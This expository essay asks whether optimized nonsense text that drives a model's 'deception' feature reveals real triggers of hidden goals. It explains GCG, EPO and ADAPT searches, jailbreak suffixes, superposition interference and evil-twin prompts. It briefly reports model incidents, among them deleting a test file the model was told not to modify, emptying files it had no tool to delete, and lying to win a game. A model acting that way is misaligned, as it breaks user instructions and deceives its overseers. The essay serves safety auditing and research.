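# Whether unnatural optimized text reveals the real triggers of a language model's unintended goals

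## What the question is and the terms it needs

Optimized text is text that a program writes by trial and error to maximize some measurable quantity inside a language model. Safety researchers use it to look for hidden problems. If a model has learned to deceive people in certain situations, and some part of its internal state corresponds to deception, a program that drives that part to an extreme might find those situations. But the program often produces a string that no reader would recognize as language, and researchers disagree about how much such a string reveals about the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

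A hypothetical auditor is examining a model a few weeks before its release. Her tools have identified a component of the model's internal state and labelled it "deception". In a large sample of ordinary text, the component's value never rises above 12 on the tools' scale. She then runs a program that can change twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) freely to raise that value, and after several thousand changes it reaches 40. The resulting tokens are fragments of code, half a surname, several kinds of bracket and a Portuguese word. She has to decide what she has learned and whether it is a reason to delay the release.

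The parts of this case exist. Anthropic lists internal features of this kind among its alignment assessment tools in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the report that accompanied the model's release. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) have programs write text to activate 205 chosen features of open models from the Gemma and Llama families.

### Tokens, activations and features

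A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows roughly 5 × 10^93 different strings of twenty tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. A search over these strings will therefore try mostly nonsense unless it is constrained. Gibberish here means an optimized string that no reader would take for ordinary language. Fluency is the opposite quality, and researchers usually measure it by how predictable a text is to a language model.

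The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that stands for the token (512 numbers in Wu and Hilton's models). The embeddings pass through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine which token comes next. Embeddings can vary smoothly, but tokens are discrete, so a point halfway between the embeddings of two words usually doesn't correspond to any text.

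A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to represent a concept. In the simplest case, its strength on an input x is the dot product w · a(x) of the direction w and the activation a(x), which is large when the activation extends far along w. Networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate the overlapping features. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active units, called SAE latents, out of a great many. Graham and colleagues chose latents as targets because, ideally, each corresponds to one meaningful concept, which single neurons seldom do.

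People or other language models name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active and guessing what those texts have in common. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) includes features labelled "deception and perception", "secret" and "revealed" (a transcoder is a close relative of the SAE). A novel about a surprise party might well activate all of these. The guess also covers only the kind of text that the labeller looked at, and the auditor's string is very different from that text.

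### Unintended goals and their triggers

An unintended goal, or hidden goal, is an aim that a model acquired in training and that its developers did not want. It may show only in some situations. A trigger is an input, or a class of inputs, on which the unwanted behaviour appears. It can be as narrow as a password or as broad as "any conversation that seems to take place after the model's release". Researchers sometimes deliberately train a trigger into a model so they can test a search for triggers against a known answer.

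Only some failures point to a goal. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly; it may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but pursues an unintended goal. Benign failures in this sense can still be harmful. A jailbreak, an input built to force a model to produce output it is trained to refuse, counts as benign even when the output is instructions for making a weapon, because the purpose behind it is the attacker's. Christiano cared more about malign failures because they push systematically toward whatever goals the system has, while benign ones resemble ordinary security holes.

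He conceded that the line is not always clear, and a recent case supports this. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news report on an Anthropic model, describes an episode in which a user forgot to give the model a tool for deleting files. The model emptied the files instead, while its internal representation of "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Although this looked competent and knowing, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that in this and similar episodes the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. An auditor who finds both an alarming feature and bad behaviour can therefore still lack evidence of an unintended goal, and she has even less evidence if her twenty tokens make the model babble or swear.

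### Why developers look for triggers before release

The main practical use for a trigger is adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which an adversary generates examples on which the model does badly, and the developers train the model on those examples to improve its worst-case performance. The paper focuses on settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

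Ordinary testing covers too few cases to rule out rare misbehavior. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, supposes that a model has a fixed but unknown chance of misbehaving at each step, independent of every other step, and that every value of this chance seems equally likely before testing. If the model then behaves acceptably for n steps, the probability of at least one failure in the next m steps is m / (m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, the probability of at least one failure in the next billion uses is therefore 99.9%. The starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but models do handle far more queries in deployment than in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily load of deployed models in the billions.

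A model's deployment distribution is the set of inputs that users and other programs send it, with their frequencies. Developers can estimate it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analyses about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5, though in one category the real rate was 21 times the prediction. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and says that adversarial testing is still needed for such behaviour. Future traffic may also differ from past traffic, particularly after a new tool or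 a large change in the product.

So developers search for triggering inputs. A search can find inputs that a random sample would miss, but it can miss some too. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu studied small models and outputs with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, searches over text often found no triggering input, although such inputs existed. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Some triggers are also impossible to write down in advance. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of a model that waits for the factors of a number nobody has yet factored. Wu and Hilton point out that training against one search method generally gives poor protection against another, so training on gibberish may not remove a trigger made of ordinary sentences.

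### Weighing a string by how often it could matter

To get around triggers that nobody can write down, Christiano had proposed that the adversary supply a description of an input in place of the input itself. Hubinger observed that some descriptions matter much more than others, because some are likelier to come true in deployment. His approximation is

P(bad behaviour in deployment) ≈ max over α of P(α holds in deployment) × P(bad behaviour, given α).

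Here α is a description that an input either fits or doesn't, such as "the user asks for medical advice" or "the input is exactly this string". The first factor is the share of real inputs that fit α. The second is the chance that the model misbehaves on an input that fits. This chance can be between zero and one even for a single fixed string, because models usually pick their output tokens partly at random. Jones and colleagues call the chance for a single query its elicitation probability, and found many queries where it was above zero but below one in a hundred.

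The product of the two factors is the probability that an input fits α and triggers the bad behaviour. This cannot exceed the overall probability of bad behaviour, so the formula gives a lower bound, which is exact when α covers every input on which the model fails. The description "any input at all" would meet that condition but would not help the auditor, because the second factor would then be the probability she was trying to estimate. She needs descriptions narrow enough that she can estimate both factors. Hubinger also notes that the formula treats every bad act as equally bad, and that replacing the probability with expected harm would correct this.

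Suppose now, with invented numbers, that a model will receive one billion messages.

| Description α | P(α holds) | P(bad, given α) | Product | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message is the auditor's string | 10^-15 | 1 | 10^-15 | 0.000001 |
| The user asks for a summary of a long document | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 2 × 10^-7 | 200 |
| The message contains an automated server log | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^-6 | 5,000 |

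The string makes the model fail every time, but it causes practically no failures in use because nobody will send it. The summaries go wrong once in 100,000 attempts and produce 200 failures. The example includes server logs because the auditor might delete her string's tokens one at a time and find that only four matter, and that those four are typical of machine-written logs. The string would then have led her to a class of inputs that does occur, and on which the model fails one time in twenty.

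A found string is deployment-relevant if it belongs to a class of inputs on which the model fails for the same reason it fails on that string, and if the product of the two factors for that class is large enough to matter given the scale of the deployment and the harm at stake. Without the requirement that the reason be the same, every string would qualify, since every string belongs to the class of all inputs.

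Importance sampling is a standard way to apply this sort of discount, and Wu and Hilton use it. One draws inputs from a distribution q that favours failures and multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability in normal use and q(x) is its probability under the search. If the search produces a string one time in ten and users would produce it one time in 10^15, the string counts as 10^-14 of a failure. Wu and Hilton could compute p(x) because their experiments used artificial input distributions with an exact formula. Nobody has such a formula for what people type to a chatbot, so an auditor has to argue for an estimate of p(x).

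The first factor, the string's frequency, can also rise by many orders of magnitude if somebody publishes the string and thousands of people paste it in. Wu and Hilton give jailbreaks as their example of a shift that makes very rare inputs common. So gibberish itself can matter in deployment for a developer worried about misuse. Publication matters much less for the question of hidden goals, because a model that misbehaves only when an attacker gives it a particular string is failing benignly in Christiano's sense.

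### Four links from a string to a danger

Between the auditor's string and the conclusion that her model is dangerous lie four claims, and she needs all of them.

1. The string activates the feature.
2. On this string, the feature still means what its label says.
3. The activation produces the behaviour that the label suggests.
4. Realistic inputs do the same as the string.

The search shows whether the string activates the feature, because it was maximizing that activation. The auditor has to infer the other three claims. If she gives each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that the whole chain holds is about one in three.

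An example from *ContextBench* shows how the label can fail, though the target there was a word, not a feature. In a short story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and experts find it either "rash" or "sound". The program had to rewrite one sentence so that the model would be more likely to predict "rash". A person would have made the politician careless, but the program wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". This raised the score because a rash is also a skin complaint, so the increase did not reflect a more negative assessment of the plan.

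The link between a feature's activation and a model's behaviour is uncertain. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes the model deleting a test file that it had been told not to modify, while a feature related to "self-aware rule breaking" was active. The timing alone doesn't show whether the feature contributed to the deletion. Conversely, in the experiments of *The Secret Agenda* (2025), models lied to win a game while features automatically labelled "deception" seldom activated.

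Opinions divide most over whether realistic inputs do the same. On one view, the string exploits directions that no real input uses. Because features overlap and the search optimizes one number without constraining the rest of the activation, it produces a mixture of features that never occurs with ordinary text, and the model's behaviour in that state does not predict its behaviour elsewhere. On the other view, the string reveals a real disposition before any natural input has triggered it. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, partly supports the second view. It describes models that look aligned on natural inputs but give way both to meaningless suffixes and to readable stories about a mother who read out a napalm recipe at bedtime, so plain language can also exploit a weakness that gibberish exposes. Christiano's 2018 essay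 adds that competent misbehaviour needs machinery that training has exercised, so if a nonsense string sets off skilled deception, that machinery must already have been at work on ordinary text. But a model that can write a convincing swindler in a novel also has that machinery, for an innocent purpose. Graham and colleagues take neither side in general. They inspect the strings by hand to separate informative shortcuts from uninformative artifacts, which depends on knowing what each string does inside the model.

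## How text is optimized to activate a chosen feature

The programs that write such strings grew out of work on image recognition, where the same idea is easier to carry out because an image is a grid of numbers that can each change by any small amount. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise and calculate how a slight change to each pixel would alter the activation of a chosen neuron, a single unit of the network. They adjust all the pixels to raise the activation, and for most of their pictures they repeat this 2,560 times. Without other constraints, the image stays full of noise that means nothing to a person, although the neuron responds to it strongly. Readable pictures need regularization, a constraint that favours images with the structure of natural ones. For example, the program can penalize sharp differences between neighbouring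 pixels, or shift and rotate the image at random before each step so that only patterns that survive these changes count. The pictures then show recognizable fur, balls and animal faces.

### From pixels to tokens

Because tokens are discrete, a program can't adjust them slightly as it does pixels. One way around this is to adjust the embeddings and then replace each with that of the nearest real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, point out that the activation can be low after this replacement. Another way is to put a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and gradually push the weights toward a single token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, did this with the Gumbel-softmax technique and reached higher activations than a simple search through existing text. Thompson and colleagues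 describe the technique's success as moderate and limited to smaller models. Later methods mostly keep real tokens at every step and use the gradient only to decide which ones to try.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best known of these methods is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to build jailbreaks. It works with any score that has a gradient, meaning the program can calculate how tiny changes in the input would affect the score. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), for instance, uses it to look for a text prompt that matches a given picture. When the score is a feature's activation, one round goes as follows.

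1. The program writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. An ordinary lookup would give the same embedding, but a multiplication has a gradient and a lookup doesn't.
2. The program runs the model once on the string to get the activation, then works backward through the layers to get the gradient. This yields a number for every vocabulary token at every position, which estimates how well that token would do there.
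3. At each position, the program keeps the k tokens with the best estimates. It then draws a batch of candidate strings at random, each of which differs from the current string by one of these tokens.
4. It runs the model on every candidate and measures the real activation.
5. The best candidate becomes the current string, and the next round begins.

*Talking Nonsense* (2024), which scored strings by the probability of a chosen output, used typical settings of 20 tokens per string, k = 256, 256 candidates per round and 1,000 rounds. One search tries 256,000 strings. With the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, a 20-token string has almost a million neighbours that differ from it by one token, so testing them all in a single round would mean trying nearly four times as many strings as the entire search does. The gradient makes the search practical by ranking all the neighbours at once.

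This ranking is only an estimate. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of hundreds. The current token's embedding is (1, 1), a candidate's is (3, 0), and the gradient at that position is (2, −1). The swap would change the embedding by (2, −1), so the estimated rise in activation is 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5. The estimate would be exact if the activation rose in a straight line from one embedding to the other. In a real network it doesn't, and the true change could be 0.3 or negative. The program therefore has to run the model on each candidate. According to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), these runs take up most of the computing time, with 512 per round in its setup.

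### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Nothing in GCG's score favours readable text, so the search normally ends in gibberish. Thompson and colleagues extended GCG in 2024 with a penalty for text that a language model finds hard to predict. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t),

where f(t) is the activation that the string t produces, H(t) is its mean cross-entropy, and λ sets how much fluency counts. To get the cross-entropy, a language model reads the string from left to right and assigns a probability p to each token given the tokens before it. The token then costs −ln p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand, and H(t) is the average cost per token. In the Pile, a large public collection of text, passages of twelve tokens have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1.

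An invented example shows what λ does. A string of four tokens has an activation of 7, and its tokens have penalties of 3, 2, 5 and 2, with a mean of 3. The program tests replacing the third token with a fragment of code. This would raise the activation to 9, but the fragment has a penalty of 11, and the fourth token's penalty would rise to 8 because it no longer follows naturally. The mean penalty would rise to 6.

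| String | Activation | Mean cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 4 |
| After the swap | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The new string scores higher at λ = 0.5, and the old one scores higher at λ = 1. They tie at λ = 2/3, the gain in activation divided by the rise in mean cross-entropy.

Nobody knows in advance which λ will give a useful string for a particular feature, so EPO keeps several strings and assigns a different λ to each. Thompson and colleagues used eight strings of twelve tokens, with λ between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, EPO uses GCG's procedure to make 32 variants of each string, then picks the best of all 256 variants for each λ. A variant of one string can therefore replace another string. Every 30 rounds, EPO keeps only one string and restarts the others from it, which helps it escape dead ends. GCG is the special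 case with one string and λ = 0.

The strings that survive the search form a frontier, along which strings with higher activation are less fluent. In one test the target was an output, the word "dog", and the score was its lead over the next-best continuation. The program rejected any string that contained the letters "dog". At the fluent end of the frontier was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", which made "dog" a plausible continuation but not the most likely one. A less fluent string, "canine not running is shown by 1.", gave "dog" a lead of 3.2. The highest lead, 4.6, came from a string that begins "canine reading Bh triv" and ends in brackets and slashes. Its perplexity, a measure of unpredictability that grows exponentially with mean cross-entropy, is about 90 times that of the string with a lead of 3.2.

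Thompson and colleagues also studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Using EPO, they found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and that "example f.ie.", which runs several of these phrases together, activates it strongly. This nonsense string suggests that the network detects several phrases separately and adds up the results. Unnatural optimized text can therefore give a correct hint about an ordinary mechanism.

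Graham and colleagues later applied EPO to their 205 SAE latents, a kind of feature the 2024 experiments had not covered. They counted only strings with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range chosen to match human text. EPO's string activated the latent more strongly than the best example from a text corpus on 95.1% of the latents. GCG's string did so on 68.8%, since most of its strings fell outside the permitted range.

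### ADAPT and the comparison of methods

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) observed that the result of a GCG search depends heavily on where it starts, and designed *ADAPT* around this. ADAPT first runs a beam search, which needs no gradient. The search begins with many single tokens, extends each with tokens to which the model assigns a high probability of coming next, keeps the strings with the highest activation and extends those again. ADAPT measures the activation at the last token, so appending alone would favour endless repetition of one strongly activating token. To avoid this, the search also inserts tokens in the middle.

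The best strings from this stage enter a second stage, where the program randomly chooses whether to swap in a token selected using the gradient, as in GCG, or one that the model predicts at that position. It divides the strings into three groups that mostly don't compete with each other, so that small variations of one early success don't replace all the other strings. The program gradually introduces a fluency penalty in the later rounds.

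Cardoso and colleagues tested four methods on 486 SAE latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, a pure beam search, on 84.0%. GCG did comparatively well in the early layers and BEAST in the last ones, and GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different latents. An auditor who tries only one method and finds nothing may have picked the wrong one for that latent.

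GCG also beat EPO on 63.2% of the latents in this test, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in the experiments of Graham and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations regardless of fluency. They also let GCG improve six strings independently and report the best, while EPO used the same effort on strings that were mostly variations of each other. A claim that one of these methods is best is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether unreadable strings counted.

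The searches in this comparison were also short. GCG ran for 50 rounds with 32 candidates per string, which comes to at most 9,600 strings, against 256,000 with the settings in *Talking Nonsense*. Cardoso and colleagues argue that short searches are appropriate here because the search has to start again for every latent, whereas a jailbreak can justify hours of computing. But an auditor with a single suspicious feature can run a much longer search, and the comparison doesn't show which method would do better in that case.

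### What the result of one search shows

Cardoso and colleagues tested the gradient's ranking on 50 latents by checking which swaps raised the activation. A token near the top of the list was not much more likely to help than one further down. But the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the large gains, which explains why GCG still works. The gradient also tended to rank punctuation and formatting tokens too low, even when they would have helped. This could matter to the auditor from the opening example, whose string contained four tokens typical of server logs. If a trigger depends on the layout of a log, the gradient may rank the decisive tokens too low for the program to try them.

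GCG's results also depend heavily on chance because it picks its candidates at random. Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from each of two starting strings on 50 latents, chosen so that most were difficult. The median gap between the highest and lowest results from the same start was 0.20 times the strongest activation in a corpus. On the auditor's scale, where that maximum was 12, this would be a gap of 2.4. Starting from text the model had generated led to higher activations than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

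The spread can be far wider. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO sixty times on the neuron for "example" phrases, each time from a different random start, and the highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. The texts that push this neuron's activation above 5 are mainly "example" phrases, but many unrelated texts produce lower activations. A researcher who ran a single search and ended at 2.4 would probably miss the neuron's main response at high activation and might infer a different explanation from the resulting string.

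A search that changes one token at a time can stop early at a local optimum, a string that no single swap improves even though a better string exists. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not increase the activation, so the search may never add the first one. This matters for real trigger phrases, which will often be longer than two tokens. Graham and colleagues designed their two variants of EPO to avoid this problem by using other language models to rewrite several tokens at once.

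So when the auditor's search ends at 40, she knows that at least one string activates the feature that strongly, but not whether 40 is the maximum. The Portuguese word and the brackets may result as much from the random choices as from the feature, and another search might end at 33 with different tokens. If she runs twenty searches from different starts and the same kind of token keeps appearing, she has better reason to think the feature responds to it. She should also be careful when comparing features, because the gap between a "deception" feature that reaches 40 and a "cooking" feature that reaches 25 may come only from luck in the searches or from different activation scales.

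Similarly, when a search finds no string that strongly activates the feature, one may still exist. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a way to test whether a search misses solutions that exist. Researchers first use brute force to find cases that have a solution, then run the search on those cases, so any failure is due to the search.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) studied a task that always has a solution. They fed a model a random string, recorded the scores it gave to possible next tokens, and had several programs try to reconstruct the string from those scores. Their own program, SODA, optimizes mixtures of tokens, somewhat as Poerner and colleagues did. On a model with 33 million parameters, SODA recovered 79.5% of strings of up to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method in a comparison that included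 GCG. It recovered every three-token string but only 13.6% of ten-token strings. On a model with three billion parameters, it recovered 42.4% of five-token strings and none with nine or ten tokens.

These rates don't carry over directly to the search for activating text. The auditor's task is easier in one way, because any string that activates the feature strongly will do, and there may be many, whereas SODA had to find one particular string. Her task is harder in another way, because she can't tell whether a search has failed without knowing how high the activation could go, and nobody knows that. When SODA fails, the remaining mismatch between the scores makes the failure clear.

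### Searching existing text instead

The standard way to find out what activates a feature is to run the model over a large corpus, record the feature's activation on every token, and read the passages with the highest values. The auditor's figure of 12 for ordinary text came from a search of this kind. One pass over the corpus covers thousands of features, whereas optimization needs a separate search for each one. Cardoso and colleagues needed about 80 seconds per search on one graphics processor. At that rate, covering the roughly 16,000 latents available for a single layer would take about fifteen days. For one feature, though, optimization takes much less compute than processing hundreds of millions of tokens.

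A corpus search can only find what the corpus contains. Suppose a phrase strongly activates a feature but occurs on average once in a billion tokens. A sample of 500 million tokens, the amount Thompson and colleagues scanned for the "example" neuron, would have only about a 39% chance of including it. Even frequent patterns can mislead if two things usually occur together. If most French passages in a corpus are about cooking, the top examples won't be enough to tell whether the feature responds to French or to cooking. A program that writes its own text can include one without the other.

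The choice of corpus also affects how a feature is interpreted. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model. In each of three text collections, the top sentences shared a clear pattern, but each pattern suggested a different meaning for the neuron. Graham and colleagues found a similar problem with an SAE latent whose strongest corpus examples were mostly about recent celebrities. EPO produced text mentioning famous people from the past that activated the latent more strongly, so the feature was broader than the examples suggested. Another latent had a misleading published description, and optimization showed that the latent responded mostly to the number "1". A safety label such as "deception" is based on the same kind of interpretation and can be wrong in the same ways.

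Olah and colleagues note that optimization usually yields only one extreme example, while a corpus shows what activates a feature weakly, moderately and strongly. A feature may be at moderate levels nearly all the time, and at those levels it may respond to something else, as the "example" neuron does. A label based on the extreme example would then describe the feature's behaviour on almost none of the text the model reads.

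Optimization does not always find stronger examples than a corpus search when the text has to stay close to ordinary language. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens. EPO reached higher activations when there was no limit on fluency. When they counted only optimized strings with a mean cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average for the Pile, the corpus scan did slightly better. For the "example" neuron, however, EPO stayed ahead even at a cross-entropy of 4. Random directions are a harsh test because most probably represent nothing in particular, but the result shows that some of EPO's advantage can come from text unlike anything in the corpus.

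Unlike optimization, a corpus search can also directly estimate how often the feature exceeds a given level in use, which is the first factor in Hubinger's formula. To get this estimate, the auditor searches recorded conversations with an earlier model and calculates the share of messages in which the feature exceeds that level. She might count 30 messages in a million above a level of 10, but probably none above 40, the level that her optimized string reached. If the messages are a random sample of future traffic, a count of zero in a million still allows a true rate of up to about three in a million at 95% confidence, or 3,000 messages in every billion.

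## What optimized gibberish does inside the model

The auditor's string drives her "deception" feature to 40, although ordinary text never took it above 12. The string may contain an unusually concentrated form of whatever the feature responds to, as "example f.ie." did for the neuron that detects "example" phrases. Or it may have nothing to do with deception and merely activate many other features whose directions overlap with this one. People who dismiss gibberish usually assume that overlap explains every such string. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, mostly on image classifiers and on prompts that reproduce a chosen output.

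### How unrelated features add up

Because of superposition, the directions of a network's features overlap. For directions of length one, the overlap is their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of a feature j as

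reading of j = a_j + Σ a_i × cos(i, j), summed over all other features i.

Here a_j is the feature's own activation, which reflects how strongly its concept is present. The sum is the interference from every other active feature that overlaps with j.

Suppose a feature's reading never exceeds 3 on natural text. A string activates 40 unrelated features, each at strength 1 and with a cosine of 0.1 to that feature's direction, while the feature's own concept is absent. The reading is 0 + 40 × 1 × 0.1 = 4, higher than on any natural text.

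Ordinary text rarely has this effect, partly because it activates few features at a time, so the sum has few terms. The overlaps also vary in sign and tend to cancel. If each of the 40 cosines were +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the sum would typically be about 0.1 × √40, or 0.6, in either direction. A search that maximizes the reading tends to select tokens whose features all have overlaps of the same sign.

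Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain that a network can filter out small amounts of interference by learning a threshold below which it treats a reading as zero. With a threshold of 1, a sentence that activates five of the 40 features gives a reading of 0.5 and leaves the target feature off, but activating all 40 easily exceeds the threshold. The effect can also build up across layers, because false activations in one layer are inputs to the next, where the search can exploit overlaps again. Overlap would explain why successful attacks look like noise, since the features they activate have no other connection to the target.

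Interference can still affect the model's behavior. A later layer that reads only along the target direction receives a value of 4 regardless of its source, so the model may behave as if the concept were present. But the 40 features would almost never be active together in ordinary text.

### Attacks that exploit interference

In the small artificial networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to attack more than tripled as the networks began to pack in more features than they had dimensions. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse, whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. When they trained networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units to withstand attacks, the networks packed in fewer features per dimension. For ResNet18, a practical image classifier, they could test only this reverse effect, and they had to measure superposition indirectly,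 by how well SAEs could reconstruct the classifier's activations. As they had predicted, the activations of the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct.

Stevinson and colleagues calculated in advance what an attack should look like. Their small networks compressed the input into fewer numbers than there were classes, then picked the class with the most evidence. This compression made the directions representing the classes overlap, and the overlaps determine which small change to the input would be most effective. The changes found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, compared with about 0 for random changes. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, so that no directions needed to overlap, all of a thousand attempted attacks failed.

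The same pattern appeared in image classifiers with an artificially narrow layer near the end. In one attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car, the altered pixels also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On a ten-class image dataset, the overlaps predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

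It is unclear how far this applies to the auditor's string. A text search can only swap whole tokens, so it may not be able to produce the best combination of overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that every attack depends on it. Their main experiments concern the final layer of a classifier. Language models do have the crowding that interference requires. For example, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from an activation of 4,096 numbers. Interference is therefore a plausible explanation for a strange string, but the auditor would need to check whether it explains hers.

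### Nonsense prompts that replace natural ones

Some gibberish has much the same effect on a model as a meaningful sentence. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) had a model write 100 answers to a natural prompt, then used GCG to look for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. They call the result an evil twin. To compare the two prompts, they average ln P(answer | original) − ln P(answer | twin) over the answers. This average estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both prompts lead to the same distribution of answers.

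One of the natural prompts was "Describe the star formation process." When GPT-4 saw the answers and had to guess the prompt, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a KL divergence of 16.3 from the original. The optimized prompt starts with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "of stars efect", and its divergence is only 4.4. A typical answer is thus about 80 times less likely after the gibberish than after the original prompt, but 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's readable question. (Such factors are large because they multiply over all the tokens of an answer.)

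An accidental overlap with one direction could hardly reproduce a whole range of answers about star formation, so evil twins show that text people can't read can still convey specific content to a model. But the search for an evil twin had to match 100 answers, while the auditor's search only had to raise a single number, so her string didn't need to mean anything.

The result also depends on where the search starts. On 100 prompts for Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, GCG's result beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when the search started from that guess, but 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Some of the meaningful words in the better twins may be left over from GPT-4's guess.

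Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 of the twins from Vicuna 7B to other models, and GPT-4 graded how faithfully each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna 7B itself received the top grade on 71 responses, compared with 75 for Google's Gemini Pro, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The twins' success on other models suggests that they do not work only through accidental features of Vicuna 7B's geometry.

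This argument has two problems. All 100 searches started from GPT-4's guesses, so any words left over from those guesses would help other models as well. Interference can also transfer between models. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, 5% of attacks carried over to separately trained networks when the features in the training data were uncorrelated, and 98% did when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements of directions. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may have many of the same accidental overlaps.

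Twins from larger Pythia models worked well on smaller ones, though twins from smaller models did worse on larger ones. Leftover words can't explain this transfer, because these searches started from arbitrary tokens. But all Pythia models saw the same training data in the same order, so the result doesn't rule out shared interference.

### Which tokens do the work

*Talking Nonsense* used GCG for a narrower task, making a model write a particular text word for word. It calls the successful strings "Babel" prompts. The search succeeded on 66% of opening sentences from Wikipedia with Vicuna 7B and 40% with Llama 2 7B, but on fewer than 3% of random token strings. Gibberish mostly steers these models toward text they were already relatively likely to produce and can't easily force an arbitrary output.

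Some Babel prompts contain recognizable clues. One that made Llama 2 write that "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis" includes "wiki", "Road in" and "Minnesota" among brackets and fragments of code. On average, only about two of a prompt's twenty tokens occur in the target text. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "ipedia", even though these tokens never appear in the targets. The models must have learned from ordinary text to associate an encyclopedic style with Wikipedia, and the search apparently found this association.

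Babel prompts are also slightly more orderly than random strings. On a measure of how uncertain each token is given the one before it, random strings scored 13.35, Babel prompts 13.08 and natural prompts 12.06, which puts Babel prompts about a fifth of the way from random to natural text. They are fragile, however. Deleting or replacing a single token made more than 70% of them fail, and deleting all the punctuation made 97% fail.

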